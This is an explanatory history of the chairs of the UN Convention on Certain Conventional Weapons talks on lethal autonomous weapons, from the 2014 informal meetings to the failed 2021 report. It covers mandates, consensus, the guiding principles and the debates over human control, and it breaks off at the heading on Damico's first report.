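# The chairs of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2014–2026

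## What a chair can do, and the first meetings under Simon-Michel and Biontino (2014–2016)

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Since 2014 states have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Most of the CCW's rules are in five protocols adopted by its parties, known as High Contracting Parties. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Many states want a sixth protocol on LAWS, but others do not, and any one of them can block it.

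Chairs of the talks have included Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France, Michael Biontino of Germany, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, Flavio Soares Damico of Brazil and Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands. Simon-Michel and Biontino ran three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, before the CCW had a formal body for the subject. The Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (GGE) has been that body since 2017. It agreed eleven guiding principles in 2019, and from 2024 it worked on a "rolling text" that its chair revised after each round.

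Consensus in the CCW means that the parties adopt a decision only if nobody objects. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kane (2018) drew on experience as the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs and contrasted this rule with that of the General Assembly, which decides by majority. In the CCW, a single state can block a mandate, the decision that sets what a group may discuss or draft and for how long. The same rule covers the group's reports. When the parties renewed the GGE in 2017, they told it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus", according to the United Nations record.

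Frustrated states can go elsewhere, and twice they have. Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, recalled that Canada took landmines out of the CCW in the 1990s and Norway did the same with cluster munitions a decade later, and that both efforts ended in treaties. (Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. Her reports on the early meetings are very detailed, and they are also an advocate's.)

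The parties must also agree on a chair, and they have done so in different ways. In 2013 they assigned the first meeting of experts to Simon-Michel, the chair of their annual meeting. In February 2022 they designated Damico through a written silence procedure, in which a proposed name is approved unless someone objects by a deadline (United Nations, 2022). Regional rotation also affects the choice. According to Kane, after a French and a German chair, the Non-Aligned states argued that it was their turn, and the post went to India.

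### The chair's tools

A chair has no vote to trade and cannot overrule anyone, but Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, argued that the office still carries influence because states give chairs jobs that states do badly on their own. One is agenda management, since someone has to decide what dozens of parties with overlapping proposals will discuss and in what order. Another is brokerage. States hide what they would accept, for fear of getting too little in return, so they can miss a deal that all of them would have preferred to no deal. A chair who hears each delegation's limits in private may see where they overlap and draft a single negotiating text around the overlap. A third job is representation, which means speaking for the group to outsiders. It has mattered less in the LAWS talks, where the chair mostly reports back to the same states.

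A chair's influence comes from information and procedure. The chair learns more than any one delegation about what the others want, and has unusual control over "who gets to say what, when, how and to what effect". Tallberg did not think chairs use this control neutrally, because they have interests of their own and putting one item ahead of another already favours somebody.

Tallberg also distinguished two ways in which talks break down. Sometimes the parties conceal their preferences and miss an agreement they could have reached. Sometimes no agreement exists that would suit them all better than having none. A chair who is a good broker can uncover a possible deal in the first case, but private meetings and clever drafting will not produce one in the second. Tallberg tested the theory mainly on negotiations in the European Union, with some on trade, security and the environment, so its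 fit with a disarmament forum still needs to be checked against the cases.

The chair of a CCW meeting has modest powers. The chair draws up the programme of work, which determines which topics get their own session. The chair also invites outside experts to open the sessions and appoints "friends of the chair", diplomats from other delegations who run some of them. Before a meeting, the chair consults governments and may circulate a "food-for-thought" paper of questions. The chair is also in charge of drafting and may issue a summary at the end.

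The chair can issue that summary without any party's assent, and so can write that many delegations favoured an idea and others doubted it, or list proposals that some parties would never accept. An agreed report needs every party's assent to every sentence, so a delegation that dislikes a phrase can insist on its removal or block the whole text. But a chair's summary commits no state to anything. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the parties merely took note of the early chairs' reports, "submitted under their own responsibility". Later chairs made fuller use of these summaries. One part of the chair's summary of the 2019 talks, a United Nations document, collects points that were not yet ready for consensus, and another sets out the chair's own views on next steps.

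### Simon-Michel and the first meeting

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on lethal autonomous robots to the Human Rights Council, and France was among the states that wanted the CCW to address them. In October Simon-Michel, who was about to chair the CCW's annual meeting, proposed at the General Assembly that "an appropriate disarmament forum" take up the subject. At the annual meeting, on 15 November, the parties agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts the following May (Wareham 2014, *Report on Activities*).

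The same diplomat suggested the subject, presided over the decision to accept it and then ran the first discussion, a clear example of agenda management. But sixteen states had supported the idea in October, and one objection in November would have blocked it. The mandate was also limited. The meeting would "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, and the chair would report on his own responsibility, "objectively reflecting the discussions held".

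Simon-Michel divided the subject by discipline. His programme for 13–16 May 2014, set out in the United Nations' *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2014), began with a general debate. Biontino then presided over the technology session, which covered how autonomous machines differ from automatic ones and how predictable robots are. Two roboticists, Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, debated the pros and cons of the weapons. Brazil's ambassador presided over ethics and sociology, Mali's over international humanitarian law (IHL), the rules that govern conduct in armed conflict, and Sierra Leone's over accountability, human rights and the law on resorting to force. Simon-Michel presided over the military session himself.

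The programme had no thematic session on what to do about autonomous weapons. Delegations could raise the idea of a ban or a code of conduct in their general statements, and some did, but the experts were there to explain the problem. All eighteen experts were men, and Norway objected to this from the floor.

On the last afternoon, Simon-Michel circulated a draft of his report. The delegations did not debate it, since the report was his own. He restored the word "informal" to the title and added four states to the list of participants. The final version, CCW/MSP/2014/3, is dated 11 June 2014.

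In four pages he recorded that autonomy seemed to involve the capacity to select and engage a target without human intervention, and that most delegations thought it too early to agree on a definition. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that France and the United States were among them. The view was common enough in the room that he had no need to promote it in France's interest. He also recorded legal concerns about whether such weapons could comply with IHL and whether anyone would answer for their mistakes. On military value, he included both the claim that the weapons would change warfare and the claim that armed forces had little interest in them. He listed exchanges of information, best practices, a moratorium on research and a pre-emptive ban as possible ways forward. He left open which of these the talks should pursue, but recorded that many delegations wanted the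 talks to continue.

The treatment of "meaningful human control" shows what a chair could include in a report that did not need states' agreement. The phrase means that people must keep real, not just nominal, control over decisions to attack. Wareham read the report as reflecting an "emerging consensus" around the idea, but the draft was more reserved. Simon-Michel wrote that "many interventions stressed" the notion's usefulness and that other delegations wanted further study. *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, by Article 36, a campaign group that had promoted the term, quotes the passage. India and the United States had both seemed hesitant about the notion. If the text had needed their agreement, the sentence would probably have been weakened or left out. The same is true of the reference to a ban, which only five states had explicitly requested.

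His public remarks were brief and conventional for a chair. In UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014), he called the weapons "a complex issue" and the discussions "very fruitful", and saw "a real interest in continuing to explore the issue at the CCW". His closing words to the delegates were more substantive. He reminded them that the CCW had dealt before with weapons not yet in service, when it banned blinding lasers. The precedent was pointed, because campaigners and several states were citing it as the model for a ban on LAWS.

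### Biontino's two meetings

In November 2014 the parties decided to hold a second meeting with much the same mandate, and the chair would again report on his own responsibility, according to the text that the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will reproduced. Biontino took over as chair. When he summed up the technical session at the 2014 meeting, he had said there was no "ready-made, generally accepted definition" of an autonomous system. Delegations widely understood that some human control should remain, he said, but not "what this control should look like".

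| Meeting | Chair | States present | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–16 May 2014 | Simon-Michel | 87 | Chair's report (CCW/MSP/2014/3) |
| 13–17 April 2015 | Biontino | 90 | Chair's report (CCW/MSP/2015/3) |
| 11–15 April 2016 | Biontino | 94 | Chair's report, with recommendations agreed by consensus (CCW/CONF.V/2) |

Biontino seems to have prepared more actively than his predecessor. Before the 2015 meeting he consulted widely and circulated a food-for-thought paper, and he gave part of the programme to transparency and "the way ahead". About a dozen states used that session to call for a formal group of experts. His report of 2 June 2015 was, in Kane's account, very detailed about where states differed. Simon-Michel had mostly described the discussion in his report, but Biontino also proposed an agenda for the next one. He urged states to deepen the debate on national legal reviews of new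 weapons, meaningful human control, command and control, and the acceptability of LAWS under the Martens Clause, an old provision that appeals to humanity and the public conscience in cases treaties do not cover.

The bigger change in 2016 came from Ravinatha Aryasinha of Sri Lanka, who presided over the annual meeting of November 2015. He secured agreement to a new line in the mandate, under which the next meeting of experts "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work" for the Fifth Review Conference, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. (A Review Conference is the CCW meeting, normally held every five years, that can set new mandates or launch negotiations on a protocol.) Biontino would still write a report in his personal capacity, but the states could now also agree on recommendations of their own.

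He used the opportunity well. He invited governments to submit papers in advance, and Canada, France, the Holy See, Japan and Switzerland did. He brought in 34 experts, twelve of them women. On the first day he told delegates he saw views converging on the point that "lethal force should not be delegated to machines without possibility of human intervention". At the start of the week he promised draft recommendations. He held consultations on the Wednesday that were open to every delegation, and offered to meet states one by one. This closely matches Tallberg's account of brokerage, in which a chair uses private conversations to draft a single text.

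The hardest phrase to agree on was again the one describing the human role. Campaigners and many states wanted "meaningful human control", while the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". The text agreed that week stressed the importance of views on "appropriate human involvement". Biontino called this a "rapprochement"; Wareham called the phrase awkward. Both descriptions seem fair, since everyone could accept the wording but it left the disagreement unresolved.

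### The complaint of delay, and the creation of the GGE

By then campaigners had grown impatient. Human Rights Watch (2015) had told the April 2015 meeting that the technology was already far ahead of the diplomacy. It wanted a formal group to show that the CCW was "not just a discussion forum". A year later Just Security (2016), an online law forum, published the observation that definitions, human control, accountability and weapons reviews were still the open issues, as they had been in 2014. On this view, panels of experts had taken the place of negotiations.

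The reply was that states did not yet know what they would be negotiating about. The *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014) cited "value in continuing our discussions". The United States had a stake in the outcome, but people outside government said similar things. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014) judged in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* that the first meeting had refined states' understanding and that the role of autonomy in the use of force needed more study. Wareham, who opposed delay, conceded in 2014 that few nations had any policy on the matter.

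That reply was convincing in 2014 but less so in 2016. By the end of Biontino's second meeting, 67 states had put their views on record since 2013, and 14 of them wanted a ban. The United States spoke favourably of more autonomy in weapons, citing precision and fewer civilian deaths, and Israel saw possible military and humanitarian benefits. China and Russia mostly commented on other states' positions. States were not divided because they lacked information, and another week of presentations probably would not have brought them together. Still, neither chair probably missed a real chance to start negotiations. In 2016 most states supported a formal group and none spoke against one, but a mandate to draft a ban would have needed the consent of governments that showed no sign of giving it.

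The April 2016 recommendations went only as far as consensus allowed. The Review Conference "may decide to establish" an open-ended GGE that would "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Reaching Critical Will's *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons* (2016) welcomed the group but complained about the verb "explore". The complaint had some merit, because the wording puts several steps between the experts and a treaty. The group was to identify the characteristics of LAWS, work towards a definition, and consider IHL, ethics, arms races and the risk that armed groups would acquire the weapons.

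Roele (2016) reported in *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* that the proposal found wide support at a preparatory meeting that ended on 2 September. When the Review Conference opened on 12 December under Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan, Human Rights Watch (2016) thanked Simon-Michel and Biontino by name and warned that without a formal group the CCW would be in "a holding pattern" while the weapons developed. The conference created the GGE that week. "Open-ended" referred to the group's membership, not its duration. SIPRI explains that all CCW parties, observer states, international organisations and NGOs may take part.

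Kane noted that the conference approved the April recommendations with only minor revisions, and concluded that a stronger recommendation brings a stronger mandate. If so, Biontino's week of drafting did more to shape the formal talks than his or Simon-Michel's reports. But the recommendations did not settle how long the GGE would meet. In April, states had widely supported about six weeks of meetings over 2017 and 2018, but they put off the decision and left "an appropriate period of time" in the text, and the GGE later got two weeks a year.

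## Gill and Gjorgjinski: drafting the guiding principles (2017–2019)

Amandeep Singh Gill, India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, chaired the GGE in its first two years. He had a degree in electronics and a doctorate in "nuclear learning in multilateral forums", according to the Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill*. The group met only once in his first year, from 13 to 17 November 2017, because some parties had not paid their contributions. Wareham recalled that campaigners called 2017 a "lost year".

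Simon-Michel and Biontino had written reports that did not commit any state to anything. Gill wanted the states to agree on something, however modest, and then add to it.

### Questions first, a definition later

Gill (2020), in *The changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict*, described the 2017 session as deliberately educational. He wanted delegates to get past the "hype" and the "dystopian fantasies" before they argued about rules. In September he circulated a food-for-thought paper of questions (CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.1), and governments submitted nine papers. He then arranged four expert panels on technology, military effects, legal and ethical questions, and cross-cutting issues (Reaching Critical Will, *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2017). Side events brought in young AI entrepreneurs. Gill thought this mattered because in seven years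 at two other UN disarmament bodies he had not seen one exchange with industry.

On the Wednesday afternoon, delegations discussed his paper and could answer each other's proposals directly. Ray Acheson of Reaching Critical Will, usually a severe critic of the talks, found the format helpful (Acheson 2017, *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*).

By Friday the group had agreed that the CCW was an appropriate framework for the subject and that IHL applied fully to LAWS. The second point was open to dispute. A separate UN group on cyber conflict had broken up that same year, chiefly over whether international law applied, and China's delegate in Geneva also raised concerns about the reference to IHL. The answer was that the CCW deals with weapons in armed conflict, where IHL is plainly relevant, whether or not that law needs additions.

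Gill put the disagreements into a chair's summary, separate from the group's shorter agreed conclusions. In the *UN Chronicle* magazine in 2018, he called the summary "a practical device to capture the diversity of views" without holding up the conclusions.

Gill treated the definition of LAWS in a similar way. Delegations disagreed about whether the talks needed a working definition. Gill worried that an early one would miss weapons nobody had built yet. He also knew that states in arms control talks like definitions that leave out their own arsenals, and he suspected that some delegates remembered the CCW's failure to agree on a cluster munitions protocol in 2011.

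In April 2018 Gill offered delegations four ways to describe the weapons, set out in the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018). They could discard characteristics irrelevant to the CCW, or build a master list and test each item against technical, legal or political criteria. They could also ask which decisions pass to a machine and who is accountable for them, or start from the consequences they wanted to avoid. Delegations stacked up attributes without having to choose among them, in what Gill called a "LEGO exercise". He postponed the questions of whether a weapon had to be lethal, whether a stop button mattered and whether LAWS already existed.

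This kept the talks moving, but it let states agree about weapons they pictured very differently. Some had in mind a machine that could understand a commander's broader intent and choose its own course of action. Others meant any system that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. One delegation described an anti-tank artillery round that scans an area 200 metres across, attacks what its sensors detect, and cannot be called off after release. Two states had approved it in legal reviews, and it had been in service for fifteen years. It seems to fit the second description but not the first.

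Gill also tried to avoid the old dispute over the terms "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment". His "sunrise slide" divided a weapon's life into stages, so that delegations could discuss what people should do at each one. By August the stages ran from political direction before development, through research, testing, deployment and use, to an assessment afterwards. He also put the competing phrases into a grid of four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns, which gave 192 ways to express the same idea.

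The slide gave opponents of "human control" something they could discuss, but it also made it easier to argue that careful design and testing can make up for little control during an attack. Some delegations answered that spreading control over several stages did not dilute responsibility, because accountability applied at every stage, but this did not address whether anyone could stop the weapon.

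### The ten possible principles

At the end of August 2018 the states agreed on a report with a chapter on "emerging commonalities". The chapter opened with ten "possible guiding principles", which the states affirmed "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" (United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018)). The first principle repeated the 2017 conclusion on international humanitarian law, and Gill later wrote that the list would have been impossible without that conclusion.

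The table lists the principles by the letters they have had since 2019, when the group inserted principle (c). The last column summarizes Richard Moyes's judgments in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019).

| | Principle, in short | Moyes's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | IHL applies fully to all weapons, including LAWS | Adds nothing; no state had denied it |
| (b) | Humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons | Some use, but obvious |
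| (c) | Human-machine interaction should ensure lawful use (added in 2019) | Useful, but a placeholder |
| (d) | States must ensure accountability, including through a human chain of command | Awkward, with some use |
| (e) | States must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful | Repeats a treaty obligation |
| (f) | Developers should consider hacking, terrorism and proliferation | Fits any weapon |
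| (g) | Risk assessment belongs in design, testing and deployment | May open up useful ground |
| (h) | States should consider using the technology to uphold IHL | Problematic; mainly a US idea |
| (i) | Policymakers should not treat the technology as human | A useful reminder |
| (j) | Policy should not hamper peaceful uses | Exaggerated anxiety |
| (k) | The CCW is an appropriate framework | Insecure; "an", not "the" |

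The report also listed four policy options: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, practical measures to improve compliance with existing law, and no new legal measures. Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty on "meaningful human control over critical functions". Germany proposed a milder mandate to agree on options for an "Outcome Document". The group recommended neither mandate. It asked for ten more days under the existing terms and was given seven.

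In his summary, Gill recorded that delegations valued the principles as an "early harvest". The states had settled what they could already agree on and left the treaty, the definition and the standard of human control for later.

### Gjorgjinski's seven days

Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, North Macedonia's chargé d'affaires in Geneva, took over as chair for 2019. Delegations had told him informally that they wanted the discussion to lead to an outcome, so he left the usual general debate off the programme. He also added an agenda item on the challenges the technology might pose to international humanitarian law. In his summary, an addendum to the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), he explained that he took the idea from the introduction to the 2018 principles, where states had noted "potential challenges".

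This was a shrewd use of agreed language. Delegations that thought existing law sufficient could still say so, but could hardly object to discussing a phrase they had accepted the year before. The item also let Gjorgjinski break up the problem with what he called the "toolbox" of IHL. IHL requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh civilian harm against military advantage and take precautions in an attack. Delegations could ask how a weapon's targets, range and surroundings affected a person's ability to do these things without first deciding what counted as autonomous.

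He attached questions to each agenda item. One was how people control the use of force with existing air defences, loitering weapons and naval mines. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) reported that on the first morning, 25 March, some delegations pushed hard to delete the questions and shorten the time for discussing the human element. Others resisted. Someone suggested a footnote saying that the questions were only the chair's and not subject to consensus, but one delegation rejected even that. The questions eventually appeared in an annex to the report. Tallberg treats agenda management as one of a chair's main sources of influence, but in the GGE the states also have to adopt the chair's programme.

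Gjorgjinski drafted possible conclusions between the March and August sessions. Before an informal meeting in May, he circulated a paper that arranged them under each of the ten principles. For a second meeting in June, he changed the structure and proposed some of the points as new principles. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019), which wanted negotiations on a protocol, was unimpressed and asked, "What does it mean to 'operationalize' guiding principles?"

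### How the wording on the human role changed

In 2018 the states had agreed that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". They repeated that humans must stay responsible for the use of force, and added that this might include intervening while a weapon was operating, where practicable, if IHL required it. On human-machine interaction, they agreed only that it would be useful to keep discussing its extent and quality.

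In August 2019 the group added a separate principle on human-machine interaction. Under this principle, (c), human-machine interaction "should ensure" that the use of these weapons complies with international law, and it may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. In deciding how much interaction a weapon needs, states should consider factors including the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

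The new text connected the human role to lawful use. The 2018 principle required someone to be accountable for the weapon but left open whether that person needed any particular influence over it. The new text's reference to context also gave later drafters a basis for limiting where and how a weapon may operate.

But principle (c) does not mention human control or intervention once a weapon is active. It also uses "should", which is weaker than the "must" in the principle on responsibility. Because interaction may occur at "various stages", a government could argue that its work in design and testing is enough. Moyes read the reference to operational context as implying that at least some interaction must come close to the weapon's use, but he conceded that a state could define the context as broadly as "at sea".

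The omission of control was deliberate. The last session ran until 03:08 on Thursday 22 August. *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (Acheson, 2019) reports that the United States objected to every reference to human control, and that France, Russia and the United Kingdom were the most vocal of the states that joined it. They accepted "consideration of the human element". Late that night the American delegation offered to discuss human control in future, and Austria, Germany, Brazil and Chile replied that they expected it to be a key subject the next year.

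Acheson blamed the chair as well as the consensus rule. When Russia wanted changes in every paragraph, the draft was put on a screen so that everyone could follow its edits, but Ireland and South Africa got no real answer when they asked why a passage on algorithmic bias had disappeared. Gjorgjinski also defended weapons reviews by saying that they had wide support, although human control, which had at least as much support, had been dropped from the draft early on and was never restored.

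The comparison does suggest that a chair can decide which objections to test and which to accept at once. But he probably could not have saved "human control". Four permanent members of the Security Council had openly opposed it, so there was no hidden compromise for him to find.

In his summary of 8 November, Gjorgjinski put back much of what the agreed report lacked. He recorded that many delegations thought meaningful human control was necessary to comply with IHL, and that some wanted direct control in both design and use. Others pointed out that many existing weapons allow no real-time supervision, or questioned whether a term with so many interpretations was helpful. He included the view that human judgment must come reasonably close in time to an attack, and the idea of limiting how long and how far a system may operate. He also restored the wording on bias whose removal Acheson had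 criticised, writing that data sets might "diminish, perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias".

Gill's summary had been an annex to the 2018 report. Gjorgjinski wrote his own summary to pick up where the agreed conclusions ended, and he sorted the material for his successor. He explained that some paragraphs of the report had consensus as worded and others marked points that needed more work.

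The summary ends with Gjorgjinski's own advice. In August the states had agreed to spend two more years on "aspects of the normative and operational framework", but not on whether to develop them as well as clarify and consider them. He urged the parties to adopt the version that included development, which he called "a hard-won space for consensus". He suggested that the normative part might set the limits of acceptable autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, and that the operational part might collect good practice for weapons within those limits. He wanted a fifth of the available days reserved for negotiation. In November the parties endorsed the principles and included "development" in the new mandate.

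### Do the principles matter?

The principles got a mixed reception. The ICRC (2019), the Red Cross body that promotes IHL, thanked Gjorgjinski for "successfully guiding" the work and welcomed the addition on human-machine interaction. France and Germany republished all eleven principles as a political declaration through their Alliance for Multilateralism. Moyes observed that this let the two countries say they had kept an earlier promise to seek such a declaration, although the content had not changed.

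More broadly, Moyes criticized states for congratulating themselves on agreeing to what was already law. Principles (a) and (e) restate existing obligations, and several others could apply to any weapon. None of the principles creates a duty that a state could breach. Moyes also thought easy affirmations did some harm because they took time and attention away from contested questions, such as the place of human rights law when police use these weapons outside armed conflict.

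Most of this criticism of the principles' content is right. Gill accepted that principles need links to practice and accountability, but replied that on a difficult and fast-moving subject a "principles-first approach allows agreements to be accumulated over time", whatever form a final agreement takes. Gjorgjinski's year as chair offers some evidence for this. He took an agenda item from the introduction to the principles and used the list to organise his first draft of conclusions. The list gained one principle during his term, and in 2020 states wrote commentaries on how to apply the principles. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later counted them among the existing "entry points" for governing AI, in a speech excerpted in CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*. Later chairs therefore had agreed text that no party could easily disown. But a state could also cite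 the same text as proof that existing law was enough, and chairs could not use the principles to overcome that argument.

### Gill's later views

Gill was proudest of the process, and in his 2018 United Nations article he called the August outcome "a plus for the multilateral ethic at a challenging moment". He praised the CCW for balancing humanitarian principles with military necessity and for including all the countries with established or emerging AI capabilities. He admitted that the forum had funding problems and that technology companies feared the stigma of taking part.

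Gill was more explicit about law the next year. In *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2019), an essay for the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, he wrote that "binding norms will eventually be necessary". But he thought principles and technical standards were a good start, because the technology seemed to shift every six months, inspectors would struggle to verify data and algorithms, and much of the expertise was in companies that had no seat in arms control talks.

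By 2020 Gill was more willing to criticise the CCW. He noted that it met for a week or two a year and gave engineers and industry no direct part in making rules. He wanted forums like it to put less emphasis on treaties and to combine legal, political and technical norms. For autonomous weapons, he proposed that states agree on national reviews and exclude any system that could not comply with IHL, an idea he repeated for a Canadian think tank (Gill, in *A New Arms Race and Global Stability*). This would enforce existing law more strictly but would not add the new prohibitions that campaigners wanted.

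In June 2022 Guterres appointed Gill envoy on technology, a post that now covers digital and emerging technologies. Much of what Gill says in that role is about AI in general, such as his remark, quoted by Common Dreams, that it is "too consequential to be shaped by a few". On weapons, the Indian broadcaster NDTV headlined an interview with him "AI Needs Rules, Not Panic. A Ban on All Killer Robots". The headline is blunter than anything in his essays, though headlines often are. It also matches the position of Guterres, who called for a treaty by 2026 to prohibit LAWS that function without human control or oversight (UNRIC's *UN addresses AI and the dangers of lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

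Gill's emphasis has probably changed more than his views. In 2019, after he had stopped being chair and before he became envoy, he already expected binding rules, and his doubts were about timing and method. He became less confident in the CCW between 2018 and 2020, but he still wanted states to build on the eleven principles there.

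## Pecsteen and Damico: a failed report and a short agreed one (2020–2023)

After the 2019 session, the GGE had two years to prepare recommendations on a "normative and operational framework" for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Three people chaired the group in that time, and the pandemic disrupted most of the first year.

Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia began 2020 as chair, with sessions planned for June and August. COVID-19 prevented the June session, and states then argued about how to meet. Most would accept online or hybrid meetings, according to Bruun's chapter in SIPRI's yearbook, *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela objected that not everyone had the technology and that time zones differed. Russia wanted to wait until everyone could come to Geneva. A hybrid session took place from 21 to 25 September without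 Russia. Delegates from 56 of the 125 parties took part, according to Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021). The group postponed its November session until people could again meet in person.

By September, Kārkliņš had left the post and Gjorgjinski, who had chaired the talks in 2019, had returned to it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* dates the new chair's first letter to 27 August.

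### A paper drawn from written commentaries

Before he left, Kārkliņš asked governments to write down how they understood the guiding principles and applied them at home. Twenty-six parties, the Non-Aligned Movement and civil society organisations sent 23 commentaries and working papers. He drew six common points from them in a "commonalities paper", which UNODA lists as CCW/GGE.1/2020/WP.1. States agreed that IHL governs the use of LAWS, that the principles apply throughout a weapon's life, and that countries need national measures to ensure lawful use. They also agreed that legal reviews must consider what is unusual about the technology, that the CCW was still the right framework, and that they had more work to do on the type and extent of human involvement or control the law requires.

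This method worked well in a year with few meetings, because no delegation could block what another wrote. But the paper could only collect views that governments already held, and it recorded little more on human control than an agreement to keep talking. Finland and France thought countries could start applying the principles, while the Non-Aligned Movement wanted more work on them first.

Gjorgjinski's summary of the September session did not appear until 19 April 2021. Six days earlier, Russia had submitted a paper on the status of the 2020 meetings. Russia could not block the summary but could still dispute its standing, and it also submitted a paper on the summary's status, which UNODA lists among the 2021 working papers.

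### Pecsteen's draft elements

Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, Belgium's ambassador, had 20 days of formal meetings in 2021, more than the GGE had ever had in one year. On 6 August, midway through the first session, he circulated a paper of draft elements for consensus recommendations. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists his revisions on 9 August and 20 September, an addendum on ethics, and four versions of a draft report between 22 November and 8 December.

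The paper used a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Pecsteen took the dividing line from a proposal by France and Germany. "Fully autonomous" weapons would be unacceptable, and "partially autonomous" ones would be subject to rules.

Moyes (2021), in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, called the paper "a very positive move" because most delegations were now discussing the same structure. He was much less impressed by its definition of prohibited weapons as those "designed to operate outside any framework of human command and control". He argued that switching a weapon on may already count as exercising some command over it, so the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would use, and that it would also allow weapons their users did not understand. He proposed asking instead whether the user can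 understand the system, whether it works reliably, and whether it is limited enough in time and space for the user to predict its effects.

Several governments also doubted that levels of autonomy could separate lawful weapons from unlawful ones. In a second yearbook chapter, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Bruun found views converging on regulating how armed forces use the weapons and prohibiting those that nobody could use in compliance with IHL.

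They disagreed about most of the rest:

- Most delegations wanted "human control" as the standard, but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those opposed.
- India, Israel and Russia insisted that the talks cover only "lethal" systems. The majority replied that a non-lethal weapon can break the law too.
- Austria, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and others wanted the recommendations to address algorithmic bias, which Russia and the United States considered premature.
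- India found the passage on weapons reviews too prescriptive and said that reviews were a national matter.
- The ICRC wanted to rule out attacks on people and allow only targets that are military by nature. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that this was legally feasible.

Some delegations objected to the exercise itself. The Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2021) noted in its reply to the paper that they wanted the group to work only from the eleven guiding principles, and Moyes reported complaints that the chair was exceeding his mandate. That complaint was weak because the 2019 mandate covered the "development" of a framework, and Pecsteen could hardly prepare recommendations on that without drafting something new.

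### The failure of December 2021

For the last session, Pecsteen proposed that the Review Conference adopt a political declaration based on his paper and give the GGE a stronger mandate. Under that mandate, the group would "negotiate an instrument" from 2022, according to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021).

India, Turkey and the United States said the declaration went beyond what states had agreed. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico answered that merely repeating the guiding principles would ignore the progress made since 2019. The United States also worried that the word "instrument" implied a treaty, and Russia wanted to renew the old mandate unchanged.

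Pecsteen publicly urged delegations to accept "constructive ambiguity", wording that each side could read in its own way. Biontino had found such a phrase in 2016, "appropriate human involvement", but the delegations then all wanted a text and disagreed about a few words in it. Under Pecsteen, some delegations did not want a new text at all.

On 8 December the group removed the substance from the report. One of the few remaining paragraphs said that states had considered different proposals "but no consensus was reached", and the report made no recommendation on future work. Accounts differ on who was most responsible. Bruun wrote that many delegations saw Russia as a significant obstacle, while Stop Killer Robots named the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia. In a later chapter, SIPRI singled out India and Cuba, and concluded that Pecsteen "had no choice" but to turn the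 draft into a chair's summary. That is probably right, given objections from so many sides. Sixteen states complained in a joint statement that governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom". They included Pecsteen's own country, Belgium, though he could hardly make the same complaint openly as chair.

His summary kept much of what the report had lost. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, he listed possible elements for a later consensus. One was that using a weapon is unlawful if its effects cannot be limited as IHL requires. Another was that a human operator or commander must exercise judgement over the operational context, including through constraints on the weapon. The United States, one of the objectors, preferred the word "judgement", so even this text leaned towards its position. He also recorded four policy options, ranging from a treaty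 to no new legal measures.

The Review Conference opened the following week, and informal consultations produced a compromise. In 2022 the GGE would "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account "the example of existing protocols". Supporters of a treaty could use the mention of protocols to argue their case. But the group got only ten days of meetings, when most delegations had wanted 15 or 20.

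### Damico's first report

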